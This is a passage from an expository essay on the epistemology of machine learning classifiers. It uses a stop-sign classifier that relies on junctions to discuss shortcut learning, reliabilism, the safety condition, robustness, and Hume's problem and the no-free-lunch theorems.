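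Most of these methods require the developer to know which training images contain the shortcut. Labelling them by hand is often too much work, and SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Rare exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If the shortcut fails in 1 percent of 500 validation images, the developer has only five images for comparing the methods.

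### Testing on data from a new source

A simpler remedy is to test the classifier on data from a new source. The developer needs labels for that data, but she doesn't need to suspect any particular feature. On 500 random images from the city with the roadworks, the classifier that reads the signs would make about 5 mistakes, and the one that relies on junctions would make about 30. The test also measures how many extra mistakes the shortcut causes there, which a heatmap can't do. DeGrave and colleagues likewise established the problem by testing on data from other hospitals, then used heatmaps to look for the cause.

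Testing on data from a new source reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. For example, both classifiers would have an error of about 1 percent in a second city with no roadworks. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing on outside data may not be enough, since patients' sex or position might predict the label in both places. A drop in accuracy also isn't enough to identify the cause, because the new images may be harder or have different labels.

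Heatmaps can help with both problems because they may reveal a shortcut before it fails. The developer can then test her suspicion, for example by editing the junction out of 200 photographs of stop signs. If the classifier no longer labels most of them "stop", she knows that it relies on the junction, but she still has to find out how often cars encounter stop signs away from junctions.

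## Whether a low error rate justifies believing an output

Suppose the car drives only in a town where stop signs stand at every junction of that sort and nowhere else. The classifier that relies on the junction then errs on 1 percent of signs in use, as it did on the test set. It answers "stop" when there is a stop sign ahead. A passenger who can't see the road believes the answer, and her belief is true. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief is justified and whether she knows there is a stop sign.

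### Reliability as justification

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, supports the sufficiency claim most directly. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that is highly likely to produce true beliefs. Reading a working thermometer is a reliable process, unlike guessing the temperature.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, explains why this view suits machine learning. If someone believes whatever a classifier answers, the probability that her belief is true equals the classifier's accuracy over the relevant cases. For the passenger this is 1 − R_Q(f), or 99 percent, so her belief is justified even though the classifier used the junction. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni connected reliability with statistical learning theory in 2007. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, list Harman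 and Kulkarni's work among the few that examine the theory as epistemology.

Reliabilists still have to decide how high the probability must be. If 99 percent is enough, the passenger is justified in believing each of the 1,000 answers she hears in a day. She then seems justified in believing that all 1,000 are right. But she should expect about ten to be wrong, and if errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is about 1 in 23,000. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, and it arises for any threshold below 100 percent if the list of beliefs is long enough. She can avoid it by being 99 percent confident of each answer instead of simply believing it.

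### Safeguards besides the error rate

A low test error may also be poor evidence of reliability in use. Durán and Formanek addressed a similar problem for computer simulations in 2018 with a view called computational reliabilism, and Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, develops it for machine learning in science. It allows people to trust a model's outputs without understanding how the model works inside. Grote and colleagues list the four safeguards it asks for instead:

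- validation, such as good results on benchmarks
- tests of robustness under varied conditions
- a record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

The junction classifier has a low test error and has performed well during a year of use in the town. It fails a robustness test on photographs with the junction edited out, but passes one that covers all the town's streets. A traffic engineer might object to its use of the junction as a shortcut, or might confirm that the council puts a stop sign at every such junction.

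Computational reliabilism has no general rule for weighing these results against each other. Grote and colleagues note that the safeguards are good practices that no single theory of knowledge supports, and that their details differ from field to field. The last two also depend on a field having settled standards for using models, but new models often unsettle those standards. Judges, for instance, still disagree about how much weight to give algorithmic risk estimates.

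If the safeguards matter only as evidence of reliability, the passenger's belief is still justified, because a year of checked answers from the town is better evidence about errors there than a set of edited photographs.

### The stopped clock and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh thinks trust requires more than justification. He defines trusting an algorithm as treating its output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry. He argues that this is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct, and that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

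His first comparison is Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone sees a clock showing 8:14 and concludes that it is 8:14. Her belief is justified because clocks are generally reliable, and it happens to be true. But the clock has stopped, so she doesn't know the time. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper on them was influential.

Vandenburgh concedes that a classifier with a shortcut differs from the clock. Reading a clock is a good method that fails here only because this clock has stopped, whereas a classifier that relies on a shortcut depends on luck every time. He therefore adds a second comparison, a hypothetical court case in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. Someone who always blamed the largest company on such evidence would usually be right.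 Yet the court should look for a witness rather than hold the company liable on this basis, because the company's share of the buses has no direct connection with who caused this crash.

A reliabilist could answer that 80 percent is too low. But even if the company ran 99 percent of the buses, making that share as reliable a basis for belief as the passenger's, it would still seem wrong to skip the search for witnesses.

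Some classifiers are accurate in much the same way, such as the program that always answers "healthy" when a disease is rare. The junction classifier is a less extreme case, because its answer depends on the image and, in this town, a junction is good evidence of a stop sign. But the junction only indicates what usually stands in such places, so the classifier would still have answered "stop" if a worker had put up a different sign that morning.

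### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

To make the idea of luck more precise, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, a requirement on knowledge that several epistemologists defend. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers express this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. If w is the actual world, d measures how different two worlds are, and ε is a small distance, then the passenger's belief is safe when

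for every world w′ with d(w, w′) < ε: if the classifier answers "stop" in w′, there is a stop sign in w′

The beliefs about the clock and the bus are both unsafe, because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later and another company could easily have caused the crash.

The distance between two worlds can be very different from the distance between their images. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, most of the pixels in her X-ray may change, but the world is almost the same. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, and Vandenburgh regards the world with the hacker as far away even though the two images are identical.

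A classifier can also use an irrelevant feature and still give safe answers. In an example adapted from Vandenburgh's, x is 1 if there is a stop sign and 0 if not, and y is 1 if there is a junction and 0 if not. The classifier computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "stop" if z is greater than 0.5. A stop sign at a junction gives 1.3, a stop sign elsewhere gives 1, and any image without a stop sign gives 0. The junction affects the score, and a heatmap could correctly show this, but the answer is always right.

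Vandenburgh's example closest to the junction classifier is a model that recognizes gulls by the water behind them. It could be very reliable, since gulls are often near water. He still counts its answers as unsafe, because if a warbler had been in the same place, the model would have called it a gull. By this reasoning, the passenger doesn't know that there is a stop sign, since the classifier would have given the same answer if a different sign had stood at the junction.

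Another of Vandenburgh's examples suggests the opposite. A Covid detector mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. He says its diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones. He suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if it is probable enough, given the model's answer. In the town, the probability of a different sign at such a junction is practically zero, so the passenger's belief is safe by this standard.

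The two examples lead to different verdicts because one changes the bird whether or not such a scene is likely, while the other covers only fairly likely cases. Vandenburgh acknowledges that animals and their backgrounds aren't really independent. A good way to decide the passenger's case is to ask why the stop signs stand where they do. A different sign could easily have been there if the council chose each sign separately and happened to choose the same one every time, but not if a bylaw requires a stop sign at every such junction.

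The probability standard also means that knowledge can depend on surroundings that a person never notices. In Goldman's 1976 example, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts. He sees it clearly, but he could easily have been looking at a fake, so he doesn't know that it is a barn. Vandenburgh applies the same idea to attacks on classifiers. Someone could fool a zoo visitor by painting a mule to look like a zebra, yet visitors to ordinary zoos still know that the zebras they see are zebras. Likewise, the possibility of an attack makes a classifier's answers unsafe only where attacks are likely enough.

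### What statistics can justify

Reliabilists can reply that using the wrong features matters only if it makes a classifier less reliable in practice, a view that Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra (2021). Measuring an error rate is also easier than finding out which features produced an answer. Suppose the junction classifier errs on 1 percent of the signs in the town, while one that reads every sign errs on 2 percent. A passenger who insists on the second because it uses the right feature gets twice as many wrong answers, and is worse off if the two classifiers' mistakes are equally serious.

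Medicine seems to support this reply. A doctor may prescribe a drug because half of the patients who took it in a trial recovered, compared with 30 percent of the others. She may not know how it works or whether it will help this patient. Her evidence is statistics about other people, yet prescribing the drug can be good medicine. If knowledge requires more than such evidence, then either much sound practice does not rest on knowledge or the requirement is too strict. Grote and colleagues likewise consider it an open question how far conditions on knowledge such as safety are compatible with good statistical practice.

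The comparison only partly helps reliabilists. The doctor needs to believe only that the drug improves this patient's chances, not that he will recover. If the trial assigned the drug at random, it also gives her evidence that the drug caused the difference in outcomes, which a correlation alone would not. In this respect, the trial resembles an experiment in which researchers paste a sign into a photograph and change nothing else.

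The example does show that people can act well without knowing the outcome. Vandenburgh relies on the common view that one must know something before acting on it, but this is hard to accept when a car is deciding whether to brake. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a few seconds and a missed stop sign could kill someone, so the car should probably brake even if the chance of a stop sign is only 10 percent. His view is more convincing for decisions such as holding a company liable, where the people affected can reasonably demand evidence about their own case.

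### Reliability over similar cases

Reliabilists also have to say which cases to count when they measure reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that they can't count every possible input, because almost no classifier would then be reliable. He cites an experiment in which an image classifier misclassified vehicles in 97 percent of their possible poses, for instance calling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Such classifiers can still do well on the images people give them.

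Buijsman therefore proposes a local measure, which counts only cases where a similar input leads to the same belief. Suppose the sign-reading classifier answers "stop" for a snow-covered sign. It reads 99 percent of all signs correctly but only about half of the snow-covered ones. If its "stop" answers on snowy signs are no more accurate than that, the passenger isn't justified in believing this one, though she would be if the sign were clear. The local measure is much better than using the overall rate for both signs.

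The proposal raises the reference class problem again, because somebody has to decide how similar the cases must be. One alternative is to describe the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the classifier about clear signs". Buijsman answers that the passenger does the same thing in her head whether the sign is clear or snowy, so theories that distinguish processes by what happens in the mind can't separate the two. Theories that distinguish processes by any factor affecting accuracy go too far, because they end up with one process that gives only right answers and another that gives only wrong ones.

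A range of similar cases can be too narrow as well. Someone who always adds when she should multiply will get 2 × 2 right, since 2 + 2 is also 4. If the range contains only this problem, her method counts as perfectly reliable. Buijsman concludes that the range needs some minimum size, and that we may not choose the range by looking at which answers are correct. According to Grote and colleagues, the range must be large enough to rule out an accidental connection between the input and the output.

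The reliability of the junction classifier's "stop" output depends on whether the range of junctions considered ends at the edge of town. Within the town, "stop" is practically always correct at such junctions. If a quarter of similar junctions in the surrounding region have a give-way sign instead, and the region has far more junctions than the town, extending the range to the region lowers the reliability to about 75 percent. A junction in the next village may look just like one across the street, so similarity between images can't determine where the range should end. The passenger needs a reason to treat the town separately, such as a local rule about stop signs.

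### Why a classifier cannot be robust everywhere

A developer might try to avoid these questions by requiring her classifier to give similar images the same answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this is usually impossible. He calls an answer robust on an image if the classifier gives the same answer on every relevantly similar image, for example every image within a fixed distance ε. He also assumes that people can trust a kind of answer only if it is robust on every image where the classifier gives it.

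In the simplest version, the developer starts with a photograph of a stop sign and changes it into one of a speed limit sign in steps smaller than ε. The classifier answers "stop" for the first image. If that answer is robust, the second image also gets "stop". The answer must be robust there too, so the third image gets "stop", and so on until the speed limit sign gets "stop". A classifier that meets the requirement therefore answers "stop" either for every image or for none. This version assumes that small steps through realistic images can connect any two realistic images.

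Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need that assumption. It says that a classifier is easily tricked into answering "stop" on an image if it doesn't give that answer there but does on a similar image. The theorem then starts from four principles:

- **Factivity:** if the classifier behaves in some way robustly, it does behave in that way.
- **Robustness:** trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs.
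- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some image, there is an image on which it is robustly absent.
- **Moore-closure:** if answering "stop" is trustworthy, then so is not being easily tricked into answering "stop".

Suppose "stop" is trustworthy and the classifier is easily tricked into answering "stop" on some image. By Moore-closure and Countermodels, there is an image on which it is robustly easy to trick, meaning that it is easy to trick on all similar images too. So none of those similar images gets the answer "stop". But by Factivity, the classifier is easy to trick on the image itself, so one of the similar images does get "stop", which is a contradiction.

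If the four principles hold, the classifier can't be easily tricked into a trustworthy answer on any image. Together with the Robustness principle, this implies that if any image similar to a given one gets the answer "stop", all of them do, so no boundary can separate "stop" from a different answer among these images.

A fixed distance ε satisfies all four principles, so it rules out such boundaries. This does no harm if the images of different categories are far apart, but in many tasks some are close together. Hornischer considers two weaker definitions. The first requires only that each image have some margin, however small. It permits boundaries by giving up Countermodels, but it is too weak. A typical neural network that answers "stop" when its estimated probability is above 0.9 meets this definition however it was trained, because its estimates change continuously with the image. The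 second requires only that similar images probably get the same answer, for example with probability above 0.7. This can also permit boundaries if one principle is dropped, and Hornischer finds it promising but not yet fully worked out.

The theorem doesn't rule out a low error rate or robust answers on most images. Robust answers can also be wrong. For example, a program that always answers "healthy" never changes its answer, even for sick patients. Hornischer compares his Robustness principle to the safety condition, but safety is easier to satisfy in one respect. A classifier could answer "stop" for the clear stop signs in the gradual series, abstain on the unclear images in the middle, and give the speed limit at the end. Its "stop" answers wouldn't all be robust, because some would be next to images on which it abstains. But they could all be safe, because every similar image that gets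 "stop" shows a stop sign.

### Hume's problem and the random sampling assumption

The classifier's reliability so far matters to the passenger only if it will continue. Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee that, because it assumes that the test images and the new ones are random draws from the same distribution. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a choice between two kinds of justification, neither of which works.

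Deduction cannot prove that stop signs won't all be blue tomorrow, because supposing that they will be involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either. Signs have looked much the same from one day to the next until now, but concluding that they will do so tomorrow requires assuming that the future resembles the past, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Spelda and Stritecky apply this to machine learning by separating two inferences. A classifier generalizes from its training images to new ones, while people infer that the conditions of use will be like those of the test. The classifier's accuracy carries over to use only if the people are right. Statistical learning theory can't justify the human inference without circularity, because it assumes random sampling from the start. Exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples makes no difference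 to their probability, is weaker but is still an assumption about cases nobody has seen.

Spelda and Stritecky prefer a different kind of justification, which they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It gives up on showing that any method is reliable and shows instead that one strategy is nearly as good as the best available method. The strategy averages the predictions of several methods, with larger weights for those that have done better so far. With m methods and n rounds of prediction, its success rate falls below that of the best method by at most

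1.78 · √( ln m / n )

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 2.7 percentage points. The result holds for any sequence of events, even if no fixed distribution produces them. It requires predictions that can be averaged, such as probabilities, a suitable loss function, and feedback after every round on how well each method did. If every available method is bad, the strategy may be bad too. So the result gives a developer a good reason to prefer this strategy to other ways of combining her classifiers, but it doesn't give the passenger a reason to believe a particular answer.

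### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved results that some philosophers regard as a more radical form of Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, and someone has tried six kinds and found none tasty. Each of the two remaining kinds may be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. The table compares a cautious rule, which predicts that neither is tasty, with an odd rule, which predicts that only the second is.

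| Truth about the two untried kinds | Error of the cautious rule | Error of the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 0% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 100% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other rule also averages 50 percent. Wolpert's theorem extends this to all learning algorithms for two categories. If every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of 50 percent on cases outside its training data. By Wolpert's reasoning, cross-validation, which selects the method that does best on held-out data, is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which selects the one that does worst.

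Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it depends on giving every possibility the same probability. In the table, the first untried kind is tasty in two of the four rows, and that would still be true if the six tried bowls had tasted different. So anyone who treats the rows as equally likely is assuming that nobody can learn anything from experience. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his own assumption first, and that it isn't clear what a probability distribution over possible learning situations would mean.

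A test result can make Wolpert's assumption look very odd. Suppose a classifier for two categories gets 9,900 of 10,000 new images right. If the correct labels were coin tosses, the probability of doing at least this well would be less than 10^-2700. Someone who kept to the assumption would have to call the result luck and still expect errors on half of the untested images. As Hume saw, this is logically possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

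A weaker result holds without the assumption. Every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. No such algorithm is best in every situation, so each must have a bias, meaning a tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others.

### Guarantees relative to a model

The reply that Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour is that many standard algorithms use more than data. They also need a model, which in the simplest case is a set F of classifiers to choose from. An algorithm called empirical risk minimization picks the classifier in F that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If F is finite and contains |F| classifiers, the expected risk of its choice exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

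√( ln |F| / (2n) )

for n random training examples. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the classifier with the most mistakes has a matching guarantee of ending up close to the worst one in F. So the first algorithm is clearly better justified than the second, whatever the distribution of cases.

The guarantee is relative to F. If the best classifier in F errs on 40 percent of cases, the algorithm's choice will do no better. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* shows that every choice of F fails in some situations, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no model has an absolute justification, one that holds in every situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that the guarantee needs random or nearly random sampling. A developer can support her model and this sampling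 assumption with other evidence, but that evidence rests on further inductive assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that seeking an ultimate justification soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald find some help in a local view of induction, which Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha defend. Sober argues that Hume made a logical slip. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think the local view defeats scepticism, because each local assumption still needs support, but it describes much better how people justify conclusions in practice.

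If the passenger relies on the junction classifier, she is assuming that the council will keep stop signs at those junctions and nowhere else. If she relies on the sign-reading classifier, she is assuming that stop signs will keep looking the same. She can check both assumptions, for example by looking up the council's plans and the national rules for road signs. If the council plans to replace half its stop signs with give-way signs next month, she should stop relying on the junction classifier when that happens, even though its measured error is still 1 percent.
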